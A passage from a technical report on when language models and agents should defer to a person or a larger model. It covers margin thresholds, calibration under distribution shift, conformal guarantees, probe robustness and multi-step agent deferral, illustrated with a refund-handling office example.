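A threshold above 100% means that, according to the fitted line, the model would defer more than half of the cases even if its predictions were always right. Neither model size nor model family predicted the thresholds. An office that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini could see far fewer deferrals even if it kept the same instructions.

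To estimate how accurate the models believed they were, the researchers measured how often the models deferred when given no accuracy figure, then found the stated accuracy that had produced the same deferral rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition (66%). The method is indirect, and several models' deferral rates did not fall steadily as stated accuracy rose. Averages also hid large errors. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but in individual conditions it ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high.

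The researchers then told two models that an error cost four times as much as a deferral, which makes 75% the right threshold. They also tried letting the models reason at greater length. The table gives the share of decisions that followed the cost rule:

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
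| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the costs barely helped Qwen unless it also reasoned. Even with the best combination, Qwen broke the rule in about one in eight decisions, although the prompt gave it both the costs and the accuracy figure.

Fine-tuning removed nearly all of these mistakes. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that read the accuracy from the prompt, multiplied the error rate by the relative cost of an error, and compared the result with 1. The fine-tuned model chose correctly in 98% to 100% of cases on every dataset, including the film task, which was not used in training.

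This success depended on the accuracy figure in the prompt. Without it, the model made up a figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and followed the rule about 84% of the time across all cost ratios. When an error cost as much as four reviews, it followed the rule only 48% to 68% of the time, because small differences in the estimate then changed the decision. The model had learned to apply the cost rule but still needed a reliable probability for each case. If the office can get that probability from a fitted margin, ordinary software can do the rest of the calculation.

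## Margins on new tasks and shifted data

Suppose the office's owner buys another company, and the office takes over its mail. The new customers use unfamiliar product names, and the model misdirects a larger share of their letters at any given margin. This is a distribution shift, a difference between the data used to fit a threshold or probe and the data it is later applied to.

When the data does not shift, a threshold carries over well to new questions. Davidov and colleagues split their test questions into random halves, set a threshold on one half to reach a chosen abstention rate, and measured the rate on the other half. The measured rate differed from the chosen rate by less than 1.2 percentage points on average for every model and dataset.

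A shift can change how the margin ranks cases, what probability corresponds to a given margin, and whether the promised error rate still holds. The ranking is usually the most robust of the three, but it can also fail.

### The same margin, a lower chance of being right

The logistic curve fitted to the office's old letters had a = 1.2 and b = −0.5. With an error costing as much as four reviews, the threshold was a margin of 1.33, where the model is right 75% of the time. Suppose that for the new customers' letters, a is still 1.2 but b is −1.5:

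| Margin | Chance of being right, old letters | Chance of being right, new letters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 41% | 20% |
| 1.33 | 75% | 52% |
| 2.17 | 89% | 75% |
| 3.80 | 98% | 96% |

Since a is still positive, the order of the new letters is unchanged, but the probabilities are wrong. Answering a new letter at the old threshold has an expected loss of 1.9 reviews, compared with one review for deferring it. The threshold for these letters would have to rise to 2.17.

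The ranking also fails if both kinds of letter arrive in one stream. An old letter with a margin of 1.4 has a 76% chance of going to the right department, and a new one with a margin of 2.0 has a 71% chance, so the riskier letter has the larger margin. To avoid this, the office would have to tell the two kinds apart and use a separate curve for each.

The error rate can exceed a promised limit even if the curve doesn't change. Suppose half of the letters the model answers have a margin of 1.5 and half have a margin of 4.0. On the old curve, 11% of the answers are wrong. If the share of answered letters with a margin of 1.5 rose to 90%, the error rate would be 19%. Each of these letters would still be worth answering under the cost rule, but an office that had promised at most 15% errors would break its promise.

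### Exchangeability

The guarantees for thresholds rest on an assumption called exchangeability. The labeled cases and the next case are exchangeable if every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. For an office with 500 labeled letters, the argument behind conformal risk control goes roughly as follows:

1. Put the 500 labeled letters and the next letter into one set of 501 and ignore their order.
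2. If they are exchangeable, each of the 501 is equally likely to be the one that arrived last.
3. The chance that the next letter gets a wrong automatic answer is therefore the share of the 501 letters that would get one.

The extra 1 in the method's formula stands for the next letter. Like the proof by Salem and colleagues, the method relies on the new case being equally likely to hold any position in the combined set. A letter from a new customer is not a random member of that set, so this condition fails and the 500 labeled letters provide no limit on the error rate for such letters.

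The exact binomial bound similarly requires that labeled and later cases be independent draws from the same source. Gogulapati (2026) used this bound in *ShiftGuard* to set thresholds for an image classifier and noted that the guarantee does not extend to shifted data.

Once the guarantee lapses, the error rate may exceed the target. A shift can cause this without introducing anything new. In tests by Salem and colleagues, increasing the share of hard questions alone made a single threshold miss its target far more often.

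### Margins and softmax scores on shifted data

Liang and colleagues tested how well the margin ranks cases after two kinds of shift. In one, the inputs look different but the right label is still on the list. In the other, the right label is missing. Their largest test used 50,000 ordinary photographs from ImageNet, 950,000 copies with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, and 17,256 photographs of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The table gives the average error rate among accepted answers for the classifier EVA, first over all coverages up to 10% and then over all coverages, which is the AURC:

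| Test images | Margin, up to 10% | Maximum softmax probability, up to 10% | Margin, all | Maximum softmax probability, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.16% | 3.20% | 2.39% | 3.38% |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 0.24% | 4.52% | 4.77% | 5.93% |
| Ordinary and unlisted | 1.04% | 13.1% | 11.7% | 12.6% |
| All three | 0.34% | 5.21% | 5.43% | 6.56% |

The difference is greatest at low coverage, where an operator with little tolerance for errors would set the threshold. Many of EVA's errors had some of the highest softmax probabilities, so a very strict threshold on that score kept those errors and discarded correct answers.

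Over all coverages, the margin led by 1.0 percentage points on ordinary photographs, 1.2 with the corrupted images and 0.9 with the unlisted objects, so these results do not show that it is especially resistant to shift. For the unlisted objects, a score based on the distance to the nearest training images did even better, with 10.8%. This fits the margin's weakness at detecting that none of the options is right.

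The margin's lead disappeared on other tasks. One classifier identified animals in photographs from automatic cameras, some of which were in places absent from its training data. Its AURC was 10.0% with the margin and 10.1% with maximum softmax probability, but at coverages up to 10%, maximum softmax probability did better, with 1.38% against 1.84% for the margin. On Amazon reviews by both familiar and new users, the AURC was 14.2% for the margin and 14.0% for maximum softmax probability.

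Liang and colleagues also tested a type of classifier that learns its own selection score during training. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten categories, the margin did about as well as the learned score and better than maximum softmax probability. On ImageNet, the margin and maximum softmax probability did about equally well, and both beat the learned score. The margin's large lead on ImageNet with EVA therefore depended partly on the classifier.

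All of these classifiers date from 2023 or earlier, and the experiments measured only ranking. Liang and colleagues left the choice of a threshold to later work.

Heng and Soh ran a newer test in 2025, though on models of about the same age. They used CLIP, which matches images with written descriptions, on ImageNet and six shifted versions of it, such as one of sketches. They rescaled the AURC so that a perfect order scores 0 and a random one scores 1. (The ten cases in the earlier table would score 0.27.) The margin averaged 0.200, and maximum softmax probability averaged 0.387. Again, the margin was already well ahead on the ordinary photographs, with 0.246 against 0.542.

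The scale of the logits may explain part of this gap. On the ordinary photographs, the highest raw logit and maximum softmax probability both scored 0.542. The two would rank cases almost identically if the logits were very small and their average hardly varied between images. In that case, a better temperature might have improved the softmax score. On Amazon reviews that included new users, maximum softmax probability remained slightly better, at 0.401 against 0.410.

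Ranking can also get worse as a shift grows. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificial data that they sheared, rotated or moved, and on medical images from a hospital system absent from the training data. The gap between the actual ranking and a perfect one widened as the shift became more severe, and the classifiers became confident in wrong answers.

Even a good ranking is of little use if the model gets almost everything wrong. *Reliable Financial Named Entity Recognition Under Domain Shift* (2026) describes models that mark names in financial text. On familiar text, 34.3% of all sentences contained an error, but at most 2% did among the 40% that the model was most confident about. On somewhat different text, keeping only the most trusted sentences lowered the error rate from 58.8% to between 15% and 25%. On very different text, about 95% of sentences contained an error, and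 none of the scores could be used to pick out a usefully large group of error-free sentences. At that level of accuracy, even a system with a perfect ranking could answer at most 5.6% of the sentences while keeping errors to 10% of those it answered.

### Probes trained on one task and used on another

A probe learns from labeled cases, so a shift can affect it in a way that it can't affect a fixed formula. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to measure how much this matters. The tasks were answering questions and summarizing texts. They kept the test data the same and trained the probes on five kinds of data, always with 1,800 examples:

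1. the same dataset as in the test
2. a range of other datasets, from both the same task and a different one
3. one other dataset from the same task
4. a range of datasets from a different task
5. one dataset from a different task

Their measure is the prediction-rejection ratio. Software withholds the least certain answers one after another and tracks the average quality of the rest. The area under this curve gives:

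prediction-rejection ratio = (area for the score − area for a random order) ÷ (area for a perfect order − area for a random order)

A perfect order scores 1, a chance order scores 0, and an order worse than chance scores below 0. If every answer is either right or wrong, the ratio is 1 minus the rescaled AURC used by Heng and Soh, so the ten cases in the earlier table would score 0.73. Stacey and colleagues mostly used a finer measure of quality, estimating how well an answer agrees with a reference.

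The probe that held up best was a small network that takes activations from a middle layer, averaged over the tokens of the answer. The table compares it with sequence probability, the probability that the model gave to its whole answer:

| Training data for the probe | Llama 3.1 8B, short answers | Llama 3.1 8B, long answers | Gemma 2 9B, short answers | Gemma 2 9B, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
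| Same dataset | 0.63 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Range of other datasets | 0.46 | 0.03 | 0.35 | 0.01 |
| One dataset, same task | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Range of datasets, different task | 0.35 | 0.12 | 0.30 | −0.05 |
| One dataset, different task | 0.32 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| None (sequence probability) | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.64 | −0.10 |

For short answers from Llama, the probe did better than sequence probability when the probe's training data matched the test data, but much worse in all four other settings. Sequence probability stayed at 0.57 because it is a fixed formula that uses no training data.

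That stability comes partly from the experiment's design. The test data never changed, so a score that needs no training could not change. The experiment shows that sequence probability avoids one source of failure, but not that it works on all data. Its performance on long answers was near chance from the start.

A model's probabilities can also become less useful for detecting errors when the text differs from its training data. In their study of financial text, Stacey and colleagues first trained models to mark names in one kind of text. They then found that, with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, the probability of the whole output got worse at detecting errors as the text became less familiar. Its score fell from 0.764 to 0.637, a larger drop than for the other signals. The top-two margin could deteriorate in the same way because it comes from the same logits, but the study did not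 report a result for it.

The probes failed because the patterns that separated good answers from bad ones on one dataset did not separate them on another. The activations still contained the information, since simple probes worked when Stacey and colleagues trained and tested them on each dataset separately.

Some design choices made probes hold up better on new tasks but barely changed their scores on familiar data, so an office that tested its probe only on familiar letters would miss the difference. In a smaller set of tests on both models, probes on the middle layer and the last layer scored 0.58 and 0.52 when the training and test datasets matched, but 0.25 and −0.05 after training on a different task. Averaging activations over the whole answer scored about the same as using the last token alone on familiar data (0.58 and 0.57), but higher on a different task (0.25 and 0.09).

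Using more complex probes or two to four times as much training data made little difference. The grading method mattered more. When a language model judged the short answers, the probe on Llama kept 46% to 81% of its score in the shifted settings, compared with 41% to 73% under the usual measure.

Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Signals to Transfer*, compared 19 kinds of input for probes on seven datasets. Probes using raw activations and attention patterns did best on data like their training data, but lost much of their advantage on other datasets. More compact inputs, including the ten highest token probabilities, held up better. Those ten include the two used to compute the margin, so this is the closest test of a probe built on margins.

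The two studies disagree on some points. Stacey and colleagues found that token probabilities alone were a weak input under larger shifts, and that linear probes, the simplest kind, could be much less robust than small networks, depending on how they were trained. Srey and colleagues found that larger probes usually transferred worse than linear ones, so neither result is a safe general rule. A probe can also keep its advantage on new data, as the classifier built on the commit-abstain circuit still outperformed the raw margin on two new collections of questions.

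### Thresholds on unseen tasks

A threshold on a score can fail even if the new task looks much like the old one. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, had a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model answer factual questions and run a self-check on each answer. They used logistic regression on 500 questions from the TriviaQA collection to turn the self-check's logit gap into a probability. They then applied the same formula to NQ-Open, another collection of factual questions. The system gave an answer if the probability was above 0.65:

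| | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Errors among answers given | 23.0% | 63.2% |
| AUROC | 0.779 | 0.648 |

Terven and colleagues scored each right answer at +0.35, each wrong one at −0.65 and each abstention at 0. On NQ-Open, the system did worse than if it had never answered, which means more than 35% of its answers were wrong. With accurate probabilities, fewer than 35% would have been. The lower AUROC shows that this shift damaged the ranking as well as the probabilities, so a new threshold could not fully repair the damage.

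Strict grading explains some of the errors. The automatic grader accepted only exact matches, and a partial review found 19 NQ-Open responses that the grader had wrongly marked as errors. Even if all 19 were among the 67 errors counted in the system's 106 answers, the error rate would still be 45%. The unreviewed answers may contain more grading mistakes.

Terven and colleagues trained a version of the model on TriviaQA to judge answers, and it did better on both collections. Its AUROC on NQ-Open was 0.787, but 45.7% of the answers it let through were wrong. Training on TriviaQA improved the ranking on NQ-Open, unlike in most of the tests by Stacey and colleagues, but did not make the threshold reliable.

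A threshold can also become unsuitable when the number of options changes. Suppose the leading option's logit is 2 above every other. Its softmax probability is 0.79 with three options and 0.13 with fifty, so a probability threshold of 0.6 would accept the first case and defer the second. A margin threshold would accept both or defer both. That is no better if the probabilities are accurate, because the leading option would be wrong 21% of the time with three options and 87% of the time with fifty. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) gives differences in the number of options as a plausible reason why one threshold on maximum probability failed across tasks. Its own score combines several inputs, including the margin and the number of options.

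That system set thresholds on familiar data for a target error rate of 10%, then applied them in nine shifted settings. Each of two Qwen models had three training runs, giving 27 tests per model. The error rate exceeded the target in 4 tests for one model and 6 for the other, although the average error rates were 5.2% and 6.2%. With a target of 5%, the method usually found no acceptable threshold, even before the shift.

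Tests on robots involve more distinct tasks. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a probe reads the activations of a model that controls a robot and raises an alarm if the robot seems likely to fail. The researchers used Learn then Test to set a threshold that was supposed to limit the rate of false alarms and catch a minimum share of failures in time, both with 90% probability.

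On familiar tasks, the false-alarm limit and the early-detection guarantee both held in every run where Learn then Test found a threshold. On unseen tasks, the false-alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs, depending on the target, and the early-detection guarantee held in 57% to 90%. With two other methods, the false-alarm limit held in at most 21% of runs on unseen tasks. This comparison gives Learn then Test an advantage, because it found no threshold in 4 to 7 of the 14 runs for most targets, and those runs are excluded from its results. Finding no threshold is still useful, because the operator learns before deployment that the probe cannot meet the target even on familiar tasks.

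### Training on more varied data

Mixed training data helped the probes in the tests by Stacey and colleagues. For short answers from Gemma, training on a range of other datasets gave a ratio of 0.35, compared with 0.11 for a single dataset from the same task. Sequence probability still did much better, at 0.64. An office that trains a probe should therefore include letters from as many sources as it can and test the probe on a source left out of training.

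Sometimes the office has no suitable hard cases, because the model answers nearly every labeled example correctly. In *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models*, Hager, Zeng and Andrews (2026) deliberately made a model worse, either by switching off parts of its computation at random or by training it to forget easy material. They then used a probe trained on the damaged model's activations to estimate the original model's confidence. On hard science questions, these probes were better calibrated than probes trained on the undamaged model, with little loss on easy questions. The method assumes that artificial uncertainty resembles real uncertainty in the model's activations.

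### Falling back on an untrained score

Another option is to use the probe for familiar cases and sequence probability for the rest. Stacey and colleagues combined the two, giving sequence probability more weight the further a case's activations were from the training data. For short answers from Llama, the combination scored 0.66 on familiar data and 0.61 after training on a range of other datasets. It scored 0.57 in the other three settings, where it did no better or worse than sequence probability.

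For long answers, the fallback score was near chance, and the combination scored 0.20 on familiar data, compared with 0.32 for the probe alone. The method also ranks each case against the whole test set, so an office that handles letters as they arrive would have to compare each one with a stored sample instead.

An image's distance from training images can also supplement the margin. Heng and Soh compared an image's distance from correctly classified training images with its distance from misclassified ones. Adding this comparison to the margin improved the average rescaled AURC for CLIP from 0.200 to 0.163. Gogulapati added a simpler distance measure to two softmax scores, which lowered the AUROC for detecting errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 0.924 to 0.881. That experiment included no shifted images, where distance would have been most likely to help.

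### Recalibrating on fresh cases

If the shift changed only b, the office could keep a = 1.2 and re-estimate b from a sample of new letters. With 100 labeled letters and an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error would be about 0.26 for b and about 0.2 for the threshold, which is precise enough to distinguish a threshold of 2.17 from one of 1.33. Recalibration would not repair a damaged ranking like the one on NQ-Open.

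The sample must include letters that the model would answer itself. The clerk already labels every deferred letter, but those all have margins below the threshold, so they are little help in estimating errors above it. The office would have to pick letters at random from all incoming mail and have someone check them.

A new guarantee takes more labels than a new estimate of b. To certify a 5% error rate with five candidate thresholds and δ = 5%, the office needs at least 90 answered letters with no errors. Gogulapati tested 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size together, which raises this minimum to 171. With 1,000 labeled images, entropy was the best score and accepted 84.8% of the test images. With 250 labeled images, no threshold could be certified for the scores that included distance. These figures come from one training run of one classifier.

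Developers can also use fresh labels to train a new probe. Srey and colleagues found that 128 to 256 labeled examples were enough to train a useful one, and that more examples added only modest gains. When the prompt changed, Salem and colleagues could restore their guarantees by recalibrating for the new one.

### Detecting a shift

Recalibration helps only if someone notices that it is needed. Without labels, software can still monitor the inputs, the margins and the share of deferred letters for changes. But if b fell from −0.5 to −1.5 while the margins stayed the same, neither the margins nor the deferral rate would reveal the change. Monitoring can also raise a false alarm when new letters look unusual but the model handles them well.

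Little evidence supports automatic monitors. *SHIFT-JEV* includes one that can switch to a stricter threshold for inputs that seem shifted. For one Qwen model, the monitor reduced the number of tests that exceeded the error target from five of 27 to four, and lowered coverage from 37.9% to 33.3%.

Checking a random sample of automatic answers is slower but measures the error rate directly. Suppose the office checks 50 automatic answers each month and investigates if it finds at least eight errors. If the true error rate is 8%, this rule causes a false alarm in about 4% of months. If the rate has risen to 20%, the office has an 81% chance of noticing the increase in the first month.

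## Deferral by agents that act in many steps

So far, the office's model has made one decision per letter. Suppose it now handles refund requests from start to finish. It reads the letter, looks up the order, checks the rules, pays the refund and writes to the customer. Such a model is an agent, meaning that it takes an action, sees the result and then chooses the next action. Each action has its own margin, so the model may interrupt a person at any step.

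Interruptions add up quickly. If each step has a 5% chance of falling below the threshold, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one interruption in 20 steps is:

1 − 0.95^20 = 0.64

To keep the chance of interrupting a task at 5%, the agent could defer only 0.26% of its steps. If small margins cluster in a few difficult tasks, the agent interrupts fewer tasks but interrupts each of those more often, and the average is still one interruption per task.

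Errors also add up, but multiplying the confidence at each step doesn't give the chance that the whole task succeeds. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show this with a coin flip in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. Suppose two steps both succeed if the coin lands heads and both fail if it lands tails. A confidence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated for each step, and the product is 0.25, but the chance that both succeed is 0.5. If one step instead succeeds on heads and the other on tails, the product is still 0.25, but they can't both succeed.

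They also measured the effect in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, where a step counted as wrong if it took the agent farther from its goal. For a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps predicted that 49% of runs would have no wrong step. The actual figure was 62%, because errors clustered in the same runs.

### Where to read the signal

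Many agents reason in writing before they act. Software could read a margin before the reasoning starts, when the agent chooses an action, or while it writes the tool call.

A probe may be able to predict what an agent will do before the agent starts reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes on two reasoning models to predict whether the model would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probes' AUROC was above 0.90 for both models on both sets of tasks. It dipped early in the reasoning and was close to 1 by the end. The probes' predictions at the start matched their predictions at the end more than 80% of the time.

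Changing the activations along the direction that separated the two decisions also changed what the models did. At the strongest setting, 11% to 79% of decisions flipped, depending on the model, the tasks and which decision the change favored. Changing the activations along an unrelated direction flipped none. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally replied that it could not play the song. After steering, it noted that the request was about playing music but still used the tool to set the volume to 100.

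An office could therefore check a tool call before the model generates any reasoning. But these probes predict which action the model will take, not whether the action is right. A strong early tendency to pay a refund would look the same whether or not the customer was owed one.

Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2026), in *ReDAct*, compared scores from the reasoning text with scores from the chosen action. They ran an 80-billion-parameter model through 100 ALFWorld tasks, and another language model judged 856 of the 2,411 steps to be wrong. The table gives the AUROC for telling right steps from wrong ones:

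| Score | Reasoning text | Chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| Average token entropy | 0.596 | 0.710 |
| Perplexity (average negative log-probability per token) | 0.616 | 0.684 |
| Probability of the whole text | 0.682 | 0.704 |

All three scores were more informative when read at the action, though the difference was small for the last one. Even at the action, the signal was modest, perhaps partly because the action follows from reasoning that may already be wrong.

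Some tokens in a tool call matter much more than others, so there is also a choice about which ones to count. When calculating the probability of a call in *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) left out the formatting tokens that appear in every call, because including them made the probability a noisier measure of confidence. An office that averaged margins over a whole call would probably need to leave them out too.

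Their method, MICE, also uses information about how the call forms inside the model. It turns the activations of each intermediate layer into text, as if that layer were the last, and measures how similar the text is to the final call. A classifier then combines these similarities with the probability of the call. The idea is that a call emerging gradually over the later layers deserves more trust than one that changes sharply at the end.

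The researchers trained the classifier on 1,500 calls to 50 tools and tested it on 750 more. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, one measure of calibration error was 0.184 for the raw probability, 0.040 for one version of MICE, and 0.041 for the raw probability after simple recalibration. The benefit of MICE was in deciding which calls to run. The researchers gave one point for a right call and none for holding back, and they varied the penalty for a wrong call. A penalty of one-ninth of a point gives a threshold of 10%, calculated as before. All the methods did about equally well at that threshold because running nearly every call was close to ideal. With penalties of 1 and 9 points, which give thresholds of 50% and 90%, MICE did better than the recalibrated probabilities. The test covered only single calls, and nobody received the calls that the system held back.

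### Early errors and late warnings

In a long task, a signal also has to arrive in time. Lin and colleagues located the first wrong step in each ALFWorld run, with a limit of 50 steps per run:

| | Qwen, 9 billion parameters | Llama, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Average position of the first error | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Stated confidence in that action | 0.86 | 0.84 |
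| Runs that later got back to where they were before the error | 60% | 63% |
| Runs with an error that still succeeded | 10% | 8% |

Most of these agents undid the damage but used too many of their remaining steps doing so. A person who stepped in near the end would have had the same problem.

The agents' stated chance of finishing the task was also least reliable late in a run. Qwen's forecasts were 12 percentage points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A formula that used only the step number predicted success with an AUROC of 0.755, compared with 0.533 for Qwen's forecasts. For Llama, the figures were 0.768 and 0.293, so its forecasts were worse than chance. A margin might behave differently from these verbalized forecasts, but any signal for an agent should predict success better than the step number does, since failing runs tend to go on longer.

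Some actions can rarely or never be undone. Suppose a wrong refund costs as much as 20 reviews, and just before the payment the agent has a 20% chance of being wrong. Asking the clerk at that point costs one review and prevents an expected loss of 0.20 × 20 = 4 reviews, for an average saving of three. After the payment, the customer writes back in confusion, and the chance that the refund was wrong rises to 60%. If the clerk can recover only one wrong payment in 20, asking now prevents an expected loss of 0.60 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.6 reviews. That is less than the one review it costs, so deferral is no longer worthwhile even though the chance of error has tripled.

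Lin and colleagues call this difference the intervention advantage:

advantage of asking = expected result if the agent asks − expected result if it continues

A single threshold on the margin doesn't account for this difference. The office could instead apply the cost rule for thresholds and require a high chance of being right before a payment and a much lower one before a search, which the agent can repeat. This would also reduce interruptions. If two of the 20 steps are irreversible and the agent defers on 5% of those and on no others, the chance of at least one interruption falls from 64% to about 10%.

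### Robots that ask a person

KnowNo, a 2023 system for robots controlled by language models, asks a person for help when more than one action remains plausible. It uses conformal prediction, which produces a list of options designed to include the right one at a chosen rate. For a 90% rate and 500 past cases, the basic method works as follows:

1. For each past case, record the probability that the model gave to the right action.
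2. Take the 50th-lowest of these probabilities as the cut-off.
3. In a new case, keep every action whose probability is at or above the cut-off.
4. Act if exactly one action remains, and otherwise ask.

With a cut-off of 0.20, the first letter's probabilities of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.02 leave two options on the list, so the system would ask a human. For the second letter, only the option with a probability of 0.97 remains, so the system would not ask. Like a margin, the list shows whether the top option has a plausible alternative, but the cut-off applies to each probability instead of to the gap between the top two.

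Like an overall error rate, the 90% covers all cases, including those in which the robot asks. If the robot acts alone in half of them, up to 20% of its own actions could be wrong. The guarantee weakens further over repeated steps. Lin and colleagues point out that a 1% risk at each of 20 steps can add up to 20% for the task unless something is known about how the steps depend on each other. Piatrashyn and colleagues add that the model has to score every possible action, which takes a lot of computation when there are many.

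Lin and colleagues describe a 2026 benchmark by Yeke and colleagues in which robotic agents tended to proceed despite uncertainty about what they saw or could physically do. Poor calibration is not necessarily the cause, because the model may produce a useful warning signal that the rest of the system ignores.

### Deferring to a larger model

Several recent systems defer to a stronger model instead of a person. In ReDAct, a small model reasons and proposes an action. If the action's perplexity is above a threshold, a larger model reasons from scratch and chooses the action instead. Piatrashyn and colleagues used 100 practice tasks to set the threshold so that the larger model would choose about five actions per task.

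In ALFWorld, this matched the success rate of the larger model alone, although the larger model handled only about 15% of the steps. The choice of steps explains only part of the gain. In MiniGrid, a simulated grid of rooms, an 80-billion-parameter model succeeded in 85.5% of tasks by itself, 95.0% when GPT-5.2 took over the steps with high perplexity, and 93.0% when GPT-5.2 took over steps at random.

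The deferrals were also poorly timed for catching irreversible errors. In ALFWorld, they became much more frequent late in a task. The researchers attribute this to the small model growing more uncertain as a failing attempt goes on. The larger model may still rescue such an attempt in a simulation, but it could not reverse a payment the small model had already made.

These results don't show that the same trigger would work with a person. If each step had an independent 15% chance of deferral, 96% of 20-step tasks would interrupt the clerk at least once. The clerk would have to read the task's history each time, and the situation might change before the reply, whereas ReDAct's simulation waits for the larger model to respond. Frequent interruptions could also make the clerk less careful.

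### Waiting for more evidence

An uncertain agent could defer at once or continue for a while in case its uncertainty falls. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, treats this choice as an optimal stopping problem, again with a larger model as the helper. As the small model writes an answer token by token, software keeps a running estimate b of the chance that the finished answer will be right. Each new signal, such as a margin, raises or lowers b according to how common that signal is in right answers compared with wrong ones.

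If the only alternative to handing over now is to finish the answer, handing over is cheaper when:

b < accuracy of the larger model − (cost of handing over − cost of the remaining tokens) ÷ cost of an error

In Shaikh's simulation, the larger model is right 90% of the time, and the penalties are 1 for an error, 0.15 for a handover and 0.002 for each of the 40 tokens. These values put the threshold at 0.83 after the first token and 0.75 after the last. Because the small model is right only 60% of the time, this rule handed over 62% of questions after a single token.

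A better rule also accounts for the value of waiting. It works backwards from the last token, comparing the loss from handing over now with the loss from one more token plus the expected loss of the best choice after that. Its threshold stayed between 0.02 and 0.08 until the end, then jumped to 0.75. It handed over 40% of questions and reached 96.0% accuracy, while the simpler rule handed over 68% and reached 93.4%.

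Waiting helps in this simulation because generating another token of a draft takes very little compute and changes nothing outside the model. For an agent about to pay a refund, waiting one more step could cost the whole refund. The best threshold just before that step could therefore be much higher than at other steps.

Shaikh also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could hand over to a 7-billion-parameter model on 257 programming tasks. The decision to hand over used an estimate based on running averages of the top-two margin, the entropy and the log-probability of the chosen token. The estimate's AUROC rose from 0.51 near the start of an answer to 0.76 at the end, so earlier handovers relied on weaker evidence. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through its answer, and accuracy rose from 62.3% to 74.7%.

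The two models together wrote slightly fewer tokens than the small model would have written alone, because many answers that would have been wrong ended early. This count overstates the saving, since each token from the larger model takes more computation. The larger model failed on 43 of the 97 tasks that the small one got wrong, so even perfectly timed deferral could have raised accuracy only to 83.3%. The test did not use the optimal schedule from the simulation, and it did not separate the margin's contribution from that of the other two signals.

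### Finding the step where help works

A signal that detects failing runs may still pick the wrong moment to intervene. To measure this directly, Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took 1,864 runs by two agents on three sets of tasks. They went back to every step except the last and tried four kinds of help at each one: a stronger model choosing the next action, criticism, advice based on past failures, and a prompt to reflect. They let the agent finish each time, which produced about 82,000 alternative endings.

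On AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps, a classifier using 14 uncertainty scores detected failing runs with an AUROC of up to 0.73. But within a failing run, the scores did little to identify which step to change. When the help was advice based on past failures, the best score had a median rank correlation of only 0.15 with the benefit of helping at each step. Help was most useful around the middle of a run, while the first step a judge marked as wrong tended to be in the last third.

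When help came at a random step of a run that would have succeeded without it, the average score also fell, by up to 0.14 for one agent and 0.32 for the other, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Li and colleagues then trained a system on the alternative endings to estimate the benefit of helping at each step, and limited how often it disturbed successful runs. The system improved results by an average of 7.8 points over leaving the agents alone. On AppWorld, their version of ReDAct's trigger raised one agent's success rate only from 69.0% to 69.4% when it intervened during the run. On ALFWorld, it raised the other agent's rate from 52.5% to 69.4%, but helping once in every run did almost as well, at 69.0%.

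All the help came from models, and a person might do less harm to successful runs, for example by approving a sound action without changing it. The office would have to test this with its own clerks, but it could not ask them to try every step of thousands of runs.

### Unclear requests and missing knowledge

The right person to ask depends on why the margin is small. Suppose a customer writes, "Please refund my last order," but placed two orders that day. The agent scores a refund for the first order at 4.1 and for the second at 4.0. Another customer names the order, but the agent doesn't know whether the rules allow a refund after 60 days. It scores approval at 4.1 and refusal at 4.0. Both margins are 0.1. In the first case, the agent should ask the customer which order they meant. In the second, it should look up the rule or ask the clerk, because the customer can't settle what the rules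 allow.

One way to tell an unclear request from a lack of knowledge is to spell out each possible reading of the request and run the model on each one. If the margin is wide whenever the letter names a specific order, the request was unclear. If the margin stays small under every reading, the model probably lacks knowledge. Lin and colleagues describe a 2024 method that compares answers to clarified versions of a request, though it does not use margins.

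They also describe a rule for choosing the question. The agent picks the one whose answer should most reduce its uncertainty about what the user wants, and asks it only if the expected reduction is worth the interruption. If the two orders are equally likely, asking which one the customer means removes one bit of uncertainty, while asking whether the customer wants a refund removes almost none.

Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, had agents score their confidence in the next action and the incompleteness of the request at every step. If the incompleteness score reached 0.5, the agent had to ask the user. Matsnev tested five models on household and shopping tasks and removed a detail, such as the color of a product, from half of the requests.

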